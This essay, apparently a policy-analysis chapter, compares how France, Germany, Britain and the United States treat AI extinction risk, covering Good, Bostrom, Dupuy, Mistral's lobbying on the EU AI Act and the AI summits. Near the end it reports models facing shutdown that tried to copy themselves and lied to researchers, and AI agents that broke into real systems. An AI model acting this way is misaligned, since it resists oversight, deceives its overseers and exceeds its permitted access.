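His friend I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with him as a codebreaker, proposed a mechanism. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Many outlets, including Gizmodo, quote the passage, but they often stop before his condition that the machine must be "docile", which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* includes.

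Good opens *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by stating that the survival of humanity depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But in a 1959 lecture, quoted by Stafforini, he had said that the outcome could be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled it. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good later suspected he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival".

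Good's argument is still at the centre of the debate. *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, an introduction to the work of CSER, the Cambridge institute, begins with him. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critique from the University of Tunis, traces two prominent American warnings of 2025 to a series of claims from Good and Nick Bostrom. They claim that an intelligence explosion produces a superintelligence, which has the wrong goals and kills everyone. The argument fails if any of these claims is false.

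Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also argued that even a small chance of extinction should matter a great deal. He used expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its value, and he counted people who have not yet been born. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, there could be 10^16 future lives. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, quotes Bostrom's conclusion that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times a million lives (10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8).

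Thorstad objects that such estimates are inflated, partly because of how they treat risk over time. To reach 10^16 lives, humanity would have to survive ten million centuries, and preventing one disaster now does not prevent disasters in later centuries. If the risk were 1% in every century, humanity could expect to last only about another hundred centuries.

### A 1% chance of extinction

Suppose engineers have built an AI system that will discover new medicines and save 100 million lives, but they tell the government there is a 1% chance it will kill everyone. Should the government let them switch it on?

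An expected-value reasoner compares 1% of the lives at stake with 99% of the 100 million lives saved, or 99 million, so the answer depends on whose lives are counted.

| Lives at stake | Expected loss | Expected lives saved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive today | 80 million | 99 million | Switch it on |
| Future people, if the 1% risk recurs every century | about 1 billion | 99 million | Refuse |
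| Bostrom's 10^16 future people | 100 trillion | 99 million | Refuse |

Thorstad's objection shrinks the expected loss by a factor of about 100,000, but in this case it does not change the decision. But if the system would also cut the risk of extinction from pandemics and nuclear war by two percentage points, someone following Bostrom's reasoning would switch it on, because humanity would be safer overall. That reasoning can therefore support building a dangerous machine as well as forbidding it. It can also justify a long wait, since Bostrom calculated in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years.

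Jonas would refuse without calculating the odds, because the government would be staking humanity's existence on an improvement, however many lives it might save. He would give the same answer if the chance of extinction were one in a million. The weakness of his rule is that somebody can always imagine a way in which a new technology might end the world, and Jonas did not say how credible a prophecy of doom must be. The rule also gives no clear answer when refusing is dangerous too. If the system would prevent other disasters, the government would have to ask whether it was more likely to cause a disaster or prevent one.

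Dupuy would first ask where the 1% came from. Casinos know the odds of a die from many past throws, and insurers know how many houses burn down each year, but there is no such record of civilisations switching on a machine like this. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage proposed avoiding this problem by treating a probability as a measure of one person's belief, shown by the bets they would accept. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, given when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, was a probability of this kind. Dupuy objects that Savage erased the difference between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. Dupuy (2013) argues in *The Precautionary Principle and Enlightened Doomsaying* that the modern calculation of chances does not apply to threats to humanity's survival.

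He gives three reasons why more research would not produce the missing number. His examples come from ecology, technology and finance, but all three reasons would apply to AI. First, a lake or forest can absorb damage for years and then collapse, with no warning until it has passed the threshold. An AI system might likewise seem controllable until it became capable enough to evade control. Second, feedback in technical systems can amplify small early differences, as might happen if AI systems helped design their successors. Third, nobody can predict a future discovery in detail without making it now.

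Dupuy also thinks that probability is the wrong way to judge such a decision. If two-thirds of the balls in an urn are black, betting on black is sensible even if a white ball comes out. But people judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than one who gets home safely, although both made the same choice. He thinks that humanity is in the driver's position, and that if the machine killed everyone, it would be absurd to defend the decision by saying that the odds had been good.

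Dupuy would worry that people hear "1%" as "99% safe" and carry on. He would want the government to treat extinction as the future it was heading for, which would presumably mean leaving the machine off, and to stay vigilant afterwards. He and Alexei Grinbaum worked out a method for this, which they call "ongoing normative assessment" in *Living with uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005). They had applied it to nanotechnology, which had also attracted apocalyptic warnings, in an earlier paper with the same main title (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2004).

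A follower of Savage would answer that governments have to decide, and that any decision implicitly gives the danger some weight. Someone who refuses to state a number still uses one, but other people cannot check or criticise it. Dupuy's theory also needs a number, since ε must be above zero, but he offers no way to measure it. His objection is most convincing against false precision. For instance, there is no evidence for choosing 1% over 2%, yet in the example above that difference could change the decision.

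### The nuclear precedent

Officials may have learned more from their country's experience with an earlier dangerous technology than from its philosophers. In March 1974, a few months after the oil shock, the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a huge nuclear power programme that Parliament had not voted on. By the early 2000s the state utility EDF ran 58 reactors, which produced about three-quarters of France's electricity. In *The Radiance of France* (1998), the historian Gabrielle Hecht showed how engineers and officials had linked reactors to national greatness.

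Germans came to see nuclear power differently. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the south-west, and the reactor was never built. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, German authorities advised parents to keep children out of sandpits, while the French radiation protection service said that no precautions were necessary. People in France still joke that the radioactive cloud stopped at the border. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

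A French official could reasonably conclude from this history that a central state with good engineers can manage a frightening technology, and that countries that give in to fear end up dependent on others. That attitude would fit the wish to "dedemonize" AI that the government's commission expressed in 2024.

But nuclear power is an ambiguous precedent. French law forbids EDF to start a reactor without authorisation, and an independent authority can order it to shut one down. No AI developer works under comparable rules, so an official who took the comparison seriously might demand licences for frontier models. Britain also fits the precedent poorly. It opened one of the first nuclear power stations in 1956 and still builds them, yet its government warns about AI more than the French government does. The French public has lived beside reactors for decades but is about as afraid of extinction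 from AI as Americans are, so the precedent might help to explain the attitude of officials but not that of voters.

### How countries decide what counts as knowledge

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, studied how countries decide which claims about risk to believe. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), she compared the politics of biotechnology in the United States, Britain and Germany. She used the term "civic epistemology" for the established ways a society tests claims before acting on them.

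In the United States, she found, opposing sides fight in public, often in court, and each tries to discredit the other's experts. People expect experts to have interests, so they trust numbers and formal tests, which look more neutral. In Britain, people put more trust in individuals with a record of public service, who examine the evidence on everyone's behalf. In Germany, institutions bring together representatives of the relevant groups and parties to look for a position they can all accept.

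The AI debates show some of these habits. Americans argued over Hubinger's percentage and over whether executives were lying to raise share prices. Britain put a trusted individual, Ian Hogarth, in charge of a small expert team. The Bundestag set up a commission on AI in 2018 with equal numbers of parliamentarians and outside experts, and the parties nominated the experts. A warning from a few researchers could spread quickly in the American system, while in Germany the researchers would first have to persuade people from industry, unions and universities. That might be one reason German officials sound calmer.

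Jasanoff's comparison explains how a claim gets considered, but not whether people believe it. She did not cover France or AI. The pattern she found in Germany also describes committees and parliaments, so it does little to explain why ordinary Germans are less afraid of extinction.

### Whether the philosophers influenced anyone

Some cases suggest that these authors changed a country's AI policy or its public's opinion of AI, but no study appears to show that any of them did. Researchers could look for influence by counting citations in official reports or by comparing how officials who have read Dupuy and those who have not judge the risk.

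By the early 1970s, several years before Jonas's book, the German government had adopted the precautionary principle in its environmental policy. The principle holds that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious harm. Scholars often credit Jonas with it, but he probably gave existing German policy a philosophical defence. Bertrand also distinguishes Jonas's ethics from the milder principle that governments use. Dupuy cites a version that allows only "proportionate" measures at an acceptable cost. He attributes it to the Maastricht treaty, though the wording comes from a French law of 1995.

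France wrote the precautionary principle into its constitution in 2005, though only for environmental damage. The principle is meant for dangers that nobody has yet proved, so the same reasoning should have made French officials more open to warnings about AI. The 2024 commission instead set the warnings aside because they were unproven.

French philosophers had ways to reach the state. Dupuy's 2022 article appeared in the Annales des Mines, the journal of the engineering corps he belonged to. Grinbaum later joined the national committee on digital ethics. Alombert sat on the Conseil national du numérique, which advised the government on digital policy. Henri Verdier, a former French ambassador for digital affairs, discusses AI with Alombert and Lemoine in *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2026). But the three focus on how AI changes minds and societies, so officials who listened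 to them would have learned to worry more about attention and loneliness than about extinction.

The best evidence of influence comes from the United States. Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) on his blog in early 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI. Even there, Bostrom's readers disagreed about how to respond to the danger. Some called for a halt to work like OpenAI's, while Altman, who also took the danger seriously, concluded that he should build the technology himself.

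The influence of these philosophers is easier to see in the words and images used in the debate. Sadin's 2018 book on AI has the subtitle "l'Enjeu du siècle" (the stake of the century), which repeats the French subtitle of Ellul's book. The paperclip machine and the intelligence explosion now appear in newspapers in all four countries. Bostrom's vocabulary had a practical advantage because it referred to AI directly and came with numbers that donors could use to compare causes. Dupuy and Jonas offered an attitude to disasters in general, which French and German readers mostly applied to climate and nuclear power.

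These traditions were never purely national. Jonas developed his ethics in New York, and Dupuy opened his Stanford paper with warnings from the British astronomer Martin Rees and the American computer scientist Bill Joy. *Confronting the Technological Society*, an essay on Ellul in the American journal *The New Atlantis*, begins with a 1962 conference on technology in California. Educated people in each country could read all of these authors.

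General pessimism about the future might explain public attitudes better than any philosopher's work. In a 2019 Ifop poll for the Fondation Jean-Jaurès, about two-thirds of French respondents expected civilisation as they knew it to collapse in the coming years, compared with about four in ten Germans. Britons and Americans were in between. The pollsters did not ask about AI, but the French were already more pessimistic than the Germans three years before ChatGPT was released. Collapsology was fashionable in France at the time, and books about it may have encouraged this pessimism, but they may also have sold because people already felt it.

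Dupuy mentions an English researcher's finding that communities tend to recognise a risk only as far as they believe it has a solution. This might explain the officials' positions. British ministers had an institute that could test the most advanced models, so they could present the danger as something they were working on. French ministers faced American systems that they could neither inspect nor stop, and the response they could offer voters was a French competitor.

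## National AI companies and their interests

French ministers can point voters to a national competitor, Mistral AI, and this gives them a reason to distrust Californian warnings about catastrophic risk. A country whose AI company is trying to catch up benefits from light rules, so its leaders can easily see such warnings as an attempt by the leading companies to stay ahead. This explains France's conduct in the 2023 negotiations over the EU's AI Act well. It explains less about French opinion generally, because French scepticism about superintelligence is older than Mistral. It also doesn't fully explain Germany's position, since German officials still resist calls to slow down although their own contender has dropped out.

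### Why a challenger fears safety rules

Many safety rules cost a small company about as much as a large one. Suppose a law required outside tests costing €30 million for each new model. A company with €30 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while a company with €500 million would spend 6%.

Slowdowns can also favour the leaders. If every developer has to stop for a year, whoever was ahead at the start is still ahead at the end. But if only the leaders slow down, their rivals catch up. A challenger should therefore welcome a voluntary slowdown by the leaders and fear a compulsory one for everybody.

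In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly and asked for an exemption from competition law so that leading developers could work together on safety measures. *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports the European replies. Mistral accused "some incumbents" of pushing for regulation that would favour them. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said he could clearly see the self-interest in making everyone behind slow down. Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI in Darmstadt, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would end up controlling their own regulator.

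Lawmakers can protect small companies by applying the strictest rules only above a threshold, as the EU's AI Act does. A company loses this protection once it is successful enough to cross the threshold. Ben Brooks of Germany's Black Forest Labs objected that "arbitrary thresholds" would discourage open innovation near the frontier.

### Mistral's rise

Three former researchers from Google and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, a month after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Less than a year later the company was worth €2 billion, according to Jacobin (2024), an American socialist magazine. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, came from Google DeepMind.

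Mistral became known for its open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. A French bank could keep using an open-weight model even if the developer went bankrupt or the American government banned AI exports. But a developer cannot take back weights it has published, and users can remove the safeguards. Rules that require developers to monitor or withdraw a dangerous model are therefore much harder for an open-weight company to follow than for OpenAI, which keeps its models on its own servers.

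After making a deal with Microsoft in 2024, Mistral sold several closed models through Microsoft's cloud service, and critics accused it of abandoning its principles. Mensch told Fortune (2025) that the company remained committed to open source.

By 2025, Mistral had few European rivals. Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025) reported that well-funded start-ups in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models. Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, a founding adviser and board member, said that Mistral was "even more alone in Europe".

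In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. According to the company's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, this was the largest share sale by a European technology company. Samsung led the round, which will pay for the computing power to train larger models. Mistral has more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus and the bank HSBC.

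Governments have a stake in Mistral's success. The French public investment bank, Bpifrance, is a shareholder, and Luxembourg became one in September. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 8 September that the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was among the investors leading the round, alongside Samsung. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same day. Americans were asking the whole industry to slow down within two weeks, just after European taxpayers had helped fund Mistral's growth.

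Mistral is still much smaller than its American rivals. In June The Next Web put Anthropic's value at roughly $965 billion, more than sixty times Mistral's at the time. Mensch conceded that Mistral did not yet have the best language models but said it was steadily closing the gap.

### The fight over foundation models in 2023

In 2023, the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to impose duties on developers of "foundation models", then the usual term for general models, such as GPT-4, on which other companies build applications. At a meeting on 9 November, officials from Germany, France and Italy opposed any such rules, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) called a sudden U-turn. Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, who advised a German member of the Parliament, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he had left thinking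 the law had at most a 10% chance of passing.

France, Germany and Italy then proposed in writing that foundation models be governed by codes of conduct, at first without any penalties, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Under their proposal, if a bank used GPT-4 to decide who gets a loan, the bank's system would have to meet the Act's requirements, while OpenAI would only have to follow a code of conduct for GPT-4.

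This principle fits ordinary software better than it fits the catastrophe scenarios. If a model can help a novice make a virus, it is dangerous as soon as someone can get hold of it, and a terrorist will not comply with rules on registering high-risk applications. AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November to warn against leaving foundation models out of the Act. A critic writing in Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, dismissed the three governments' proposal as lofty principles that nobody outside the companies would check.

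#### How much the companies influenced governments

France and Germany were open about their economic motive, arguing that the proposed rules would harm home-grown companies such as Mistral (IAPP). The German government enthusiastically supported Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company backed by SAP and Bosch (Fortune, 2023).

Mistral also had unusually close ties to the French government. That summer it had opened a lobbying office in Brussels and put Cédric O, the former digital minister, in charge of EU relations. According to Social Europe, O was known to have influence with President Macron. In December, French senators criticised the government's position and O's alleged conflicts of interest (PYMNTS, *French Senators Criticize Government's Role in EU AI Act Negotiations*, 2023).

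Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had captured the process together with the big technology companies. It has good evidence that the companies applied pressure, but less evidence that the pressure decided the outcome. Italy signed the joint paper even though it had no model developer as prominent as either start-up, and the Commission had already built its original 2021 proposal around the principle of regulating uses.

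American companies also wanted weaker rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) used internal documents to show how they lobbied to limit the regulation of foundation models. Mistral was negotiating its partnership with Microsoft while it was lobbying, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. The American companies' lobbying weakens Mistral's current argument that they want strict rules to keep challengers out. The AI Act was their chance to get such rules, but in 2023 they sought weaker ones, as the challengers did.

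#### What the final Act kept

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept binding duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine companies that do not comply.

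The three governments got part of what they wanted. Developers of open-weight models do not have to write most of the technical documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, and Mistral's first models fell below the threshold of 10^25 calculations. The codes of conduct became a Code of Practice, but companies that refuse to sign it still have to obey the law. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the Act largely exempted general-purpose AI, which is fair for smaller models but not for the most powerful ones.

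France was the last country to drop its objections to the AI Act, just before the EU's ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. Germany had dropped its objections at the end of January.

Mistral has kept trying to delay the AI Act while preparing to follow it. In July 2025, Mistral and Black Forest Labs joined more than 45 business leaders who asked for a two-year postponement (Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025)). The same month, Mistral signed the Code of Practice, which commits it to assessing the risk of loss of control. Meta refused to sign, having called an early draft "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

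### Arthur Mensch's case against the warnings

Mensch's view of safety in 2023 followed from his view that a model is a tool. He told Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, that Mistral's models were "almost as a programming language", which people can use to write both useful software and malware. Mistral's first model gave detailed instructions for making a bomb, which its competitors' chatbots refused to do, and Mensch said the model's answer was not a mistake. A few weeks later the three governments made the same distinction between a tool and its uses, although they could have taken it from the Commission's 2021 proposal rather than from Mensch.

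In 2024, Mistral AI's CEO, Arthur Mensch, called American executives' fascination with superhuman AI "very religious" (Fortune, 2024). He has since named human laziness as the greatest risk from AI, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Mistral AI CEO Sounds Alarm*.

Mensch made his sharpest attack on warnings about extreme AI risks at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested there that the world might need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, because "true superintelligence" could be a couple of years away. Amodei had published a long essay about the dangers a few weeks earlier. On 20 February, Mensch told Le Monde and the radio station France Inter that the extreme risks were "still science fiction" and that the speeches about them were deliberate diversions, according to Le Monde's *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks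 of artificial intelligence are often "distraction tactics"*.

Mensch thinks the real near-term risk is that AI will influence how people think and vote on a massive scale. If most voters ask the same two or three chatbots about the candidates, the companies behind those chatbots could change an election result without anyone noticing. He pointed out that the people who control such tools are the same people who talk about extreme risks.

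This is a serious danger, which the EU's Code of Practice also covers. It is also the danger Mistral gains most from emphasising, because the obvious remedy for an American "information oligopoly" is a European assistant. In a foreword to the company's proposals for Europe, Mensch, its chief executive, blamed reliance on foreign technology for the continent's problems, from surveillance to the loss of democratic freedoms. His argument about motives therefore applies to him as much as to Altman.

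Other remarks by Mensch are less reassuring than his talk of science fiction. He told a French commission of inquiry that modern models can orchestrate cyberattacks, and that Mistral's models could find the same weaknesses as Anthropic's Mythos (The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*). He concluded that the French army should not let Mythos scan its code, because the army would become dependent on an American company. But if he is right about Mistral's models, and the company publishes their weights, attackers will have the same abilities.

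In September 2026 Mensch told the American channel CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence" of some competitors (Constantin, 2026). An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, and Anthropic's models had reached real systems during tests. Mensch said that companies need ways to contain AI agents, because agents with many tools can do things nobody expects. This departs from his 2023 comparison of AI to a programming language, which does not act on its own initiative. He now accepts a small-scale version of the problem that worries safety researchers, but he blames careless companies for it. He also said that Mistral sells its customers systems to monitor their agents.

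Arthur Mensch said that Mistral had no plans to slow down and that the American lead was "not extremely large". In October he again played down apocalyptic risks and promised that Mistral would catch up with the American AI giants within months (Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026)). When Pope Leo XIV called for AI to be "disarmed", Mensch replied that Europe needs its own capabilities as long as it has threatening adversaries (Gizmodo).

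### Companies in Germany, Britain and the United States

Aleph Alpha was only briefly Germany's equivalent of Mistral. Jonas Andrulis, a former Apple researcher, co-founded it in 2019. In November 2023, during the fight over foundation models, the company announced more than $500 million in funding. By autumn 2024 it had stopped trying to match the largest language models, and it now concentrates on helping companies and public bodies use AI. Andrulis said having a European language model was not enough to make a business.

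Google DeepMind began as an independent London company in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. British ministers are proud of DeepMind, but they have no need to protect it from American competitors because an American company owns it. That fits their readiness to talk about catastrophic risk, though the fear of losing access to American models still holds them back from regulating.

American companies disagree about the risks of AI and how fast to develop it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI have all warned of the risks and agreed that the pace needs to be controlled. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all three, has not. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, a French-American platform where developers share open models. He wrote that it was time to accelerate, but he endorsed the proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to place independent evaluators inside AI companies.

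### Are the warnings sincere or strategic?

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), from the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, Nicolas Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have found a better method than the tobacco companies, which met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence that smoking kills by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies draw attention to enormous future dangers, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and present themselves as the only people able to control the technology.

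Kayser-Bril's main evidence is timing. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Musk and other executives signed the letter asking for a pause, but none of them paused. That September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the language of the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they secretly agreed on a plan.

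The evidence has weaknesses. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the letter asking for a pause, so they did not break a promise by continuing. Musk did sign it and announced xAI four months later, so he is a much better example. Kayser-Bril also says that American government documents from 2016 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. But a White House report from that year, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, described a scenario in which superintelligent machines leave humans extinct. It concluded that such long-term concerns should have little influence on current policy.

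The 2023 negotiations are harder to reconcile with his theory. The companies and governments that wanted weaker rules for foundation models said the models were not dangerous in themselves, and did not talk about extinction. People who worried about catastrophe generally wanted the rules to cover the models, and the systemic-risk duties, which apply to the largest companies, partly reflect their concerns.

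Some executives were also worried about AI before they had anything to sell. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". These statements could still have had a commercial motive, since both men were already interested in building AI and would benefit if investors thought it very powerful. That explanation is less plausible for Legg, who was speaking to a small online community that worried about AI and was unlikely to include many customers.

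Researchers who leave give up more than they gain. Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, wrote after Coxon's resignation that he sincerely believed AI could kill everyone (*Un chercheur en IA Google démissionne et met en garde* translates the message). Researchers like him show that the fear is real inside the companies, but they do not prove that executives share it.

Actions that companies take at their own expense are better evidence of what their leaders believe. The day before Mensch spoke to CNBC, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's safety standards, according to Constantin. The cancellation is hard to explain as marketing, but it does not show that OpenAI's leaders fear extinction, since a company may also cancel a release to avoid lawsuits or embarrassment.

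Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, and he regards AI companies' talk of danger as a radically new trick. Companies usually hide dangers because frightened people buy less and demand stricter laws. A simpler explanation for the AI executives' warnings is that some of them probably believe what they say.

Executives' warnings about AI can be both sincere and self-interested. Someone who believes that superintelligence is coming and that careless people might build it first has reason both to warn the public and to try to win the race. The theory that these warnings are strategic is most useful for judging the policies executives propose. Amodei's fear may be genuine, but an exemption from competition law for the leading companies would still deserve suspicion. Embedded evaluators with real powers would constrain those companies, so that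 proposal is easier to take at face value.

Two members of the Trump administration, neither of whom has a European company to protect, have made the same accusation. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, told technology companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was purely altruistic. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, warned of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering.

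### Did Mistral make France sceptical?

French experts dismissed superintelligence well before Mistral was founded in April 2023. In March 2017 Parliament's science office, Opecst, published a report calling for AI that was "maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée" (controlled, useful and demystified). The same year, the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who chaired the ethics committee of France's national research centre, argued in his book *Le Mythe de la Singularité* that fears of machines overtaking humanity had no scientific basis. In 2019 Yann LeCun and the American neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote an article titled "Don't Fear the Terminator". The government's wish to "dedemonize" AI in 2024 continued this tradition.

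French policy on AI regulation changed after Mistral appeared. In May 2022, when France chaired the negotiations between EU governments, its draft applied some of the AI Act's high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI that could be used for high-risk purposes. Eighteen months later, France was opposing binding rules for the underlying models. The 2022 draft is an imperfect guide to what France wanted, because the country chairing negotiations looks for a compromise. Between the two dates, ChatGPT had also shown how much money was at stake. Still, the most obvious change in France was that it now had a company the rules might hurt, and French officials gave that as their reason for opposing them.

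Germany is the best test of whether a government needs a leading national AI company to resist a slowdown in AI development. By September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha had been out of the frontier AI race for two years, yet the digital ministry told Loeve and colleagues that stopping AI development was unrealistic because Europe needed digital sovereignty. Daniel Abbou, the head of the German AI industry association, called the debate irrelevant to European companies until they had caught up. In October, the chief executive of DeepL, a German translation company, said that Europe needs its own models, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warned that it would otherwise get "leftovers" (Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*).

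Wanting a national AI champion can therefore have much the same effect as having one, though the degree may differ. Germany accepted the AI Act sooner than France, and its ministry called a halt impractical, while Lescure accused the Americans of selfishness. These two statements and one vote are limited evidence of a difference.

Commercial interests did not stop American AI companies from warning about catastrophe, partly because strict rules threaten them less than they threaten start-ups, which would struggle to pay for the required tests. Warning about a product's power also advertises it. In addition, the companies compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom worry about catastrophe, and an executive who mocked those worries would lose some of these researchers to a rival.

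The self-interest of American companies is easier to see in what they lobbied for. The heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft met European leaders during the negotiations over the AI Act, and their companies tried to limit its rules on the most powerful models even as Altman and Hassabis were signing a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

Market position does not reliably predict which executives warn about AI. Musk's xAI was a latecomer, like Mistral, yet Musk has warned of catastrophe for years. Meta rejected Europe's Code of Practice and long employed LeCun, but its head of AI now warns against handing society over to machines, according to Euronews' *Le patron de l’IA de Meta alerte* (2026). If commercial interest alone decided what executives say, both should be playing down the risk, as Mensch does.

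## The 2025 Paris summit and French government policy

The French government has changed its position on catastrophic risk more than French companies have. In February 2025 President Macron hosted an international AI summit in Paris whose agenda left out loss of control. In November 2026 he hosted another meeting there, where governments and AI companies signed a declaration that lists loss of control among the dangers they must manage. Throughout, he urged Europe to build its own AI faster. French officials seem to judge safety proposals partly by which country is promoting them. They distrusted the subject while the United States and Britain led on it, and took it up after the US government lost interest and AI agents began breaking into real systems.

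### Bletchley Park, Seoul and Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ministers wanted to discuss the most capable models, particularly the danger that terrorists would use them to make weapons of mass destruction or that future systems would escape human control. France was one of 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, disliked the summit's emphasis on these dangers, and notes in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025) that the declaration warned of "catastrophic" harm and of problems in keeping AI aligned with human intent. A few companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, and Britain and the United States each set up an institute to do the testing.

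Some of the earliest objections to the focus on catastrophic AI risk came from the American government. On the opening day of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, Kamala Harris, then vice president, gave a speech in London in which she described a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not existential for him. French officials later made much the same argument.

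The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most specific promises. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, France, Canada and South Korea signed voluntary commitments to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. According to the Nigerian broadcaster TVC News, governments and companies also agreed that the Paris summit would define "red lines", levels of risk at which countries would require safeguards. For example, a red line might have required developers to add protections to a model that could guide a novice through making a known virus before releasing it anywhere.

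The move away from Bletchley's focus on safety began before France took over as host. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment two months after the Seoul summit, records that the Korean hosts dropped "safety" from the title and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. MacCarthy, however, remembers Seoul as concerned with little besides safety.

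India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026. There, Sam Altman suggested an international agency for superintelligence, and Arthur Mensch of Mistral dismissed the extreme risks as science fiction. No one at either summit turned the Seoul commitments into requirements.

### Why Paris held an "Action" summit

The French organisers called their event the AI Action Summit. Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, has a doctorate in AI and once ran a company that makes facial recognition systems. Macron's office offered her the job while she was finishing the report of the government's 2024 AI commission.

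Safety became one of five themes at the summit, alongside AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. Sessions on different themes took place at the same time. The agenda did not mention the possibility of AI escaping human control.

Bouverot gave several reasons, including that there was "no evidence of that risk today" and that the Bletchley summit had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment", when ChatGPT was new and fascinated the public. She thought people around the world had since turned their attention to AI's tangible effects, and that France was following this change rather than causing it. She also wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. In her view, companies had already made plenty of commitments, so the task was to make them fit together.

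Bouverot was right that the debate had moved on before Paris, as Harris's speech and the Seoul agenda show. Her claim about evidence is weaker. Two months before the summit, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, put models in a fictional situation where they were about to be shut down. Some of them, including OpenAI's o1, tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied when the researchers asked why. The situation was artificial, so the experiment shows little about how models behave in ordinary use. It was still evidence, and she could more accurately have said that experts disagreed about what it meant.

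Yoshua Bengio's first *International AI Safety Report*, which 30 countries backed, had come out a few weeks before the summit and summarised what scientists agreed on. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, the organisers put discussion of the report in a back room.

Bouverot's own priorities included a foundation that would pay for public datasets, for instance in languages that AI companies neglect. Governments would provide half of its money, and industry and charitable donors the rest. Her example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which depended on a public database that biologists had filled over decades. She also wanted a coalition to measure AI's environmental impact and reward efficient designs.

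### The money, the speeches and the declaration

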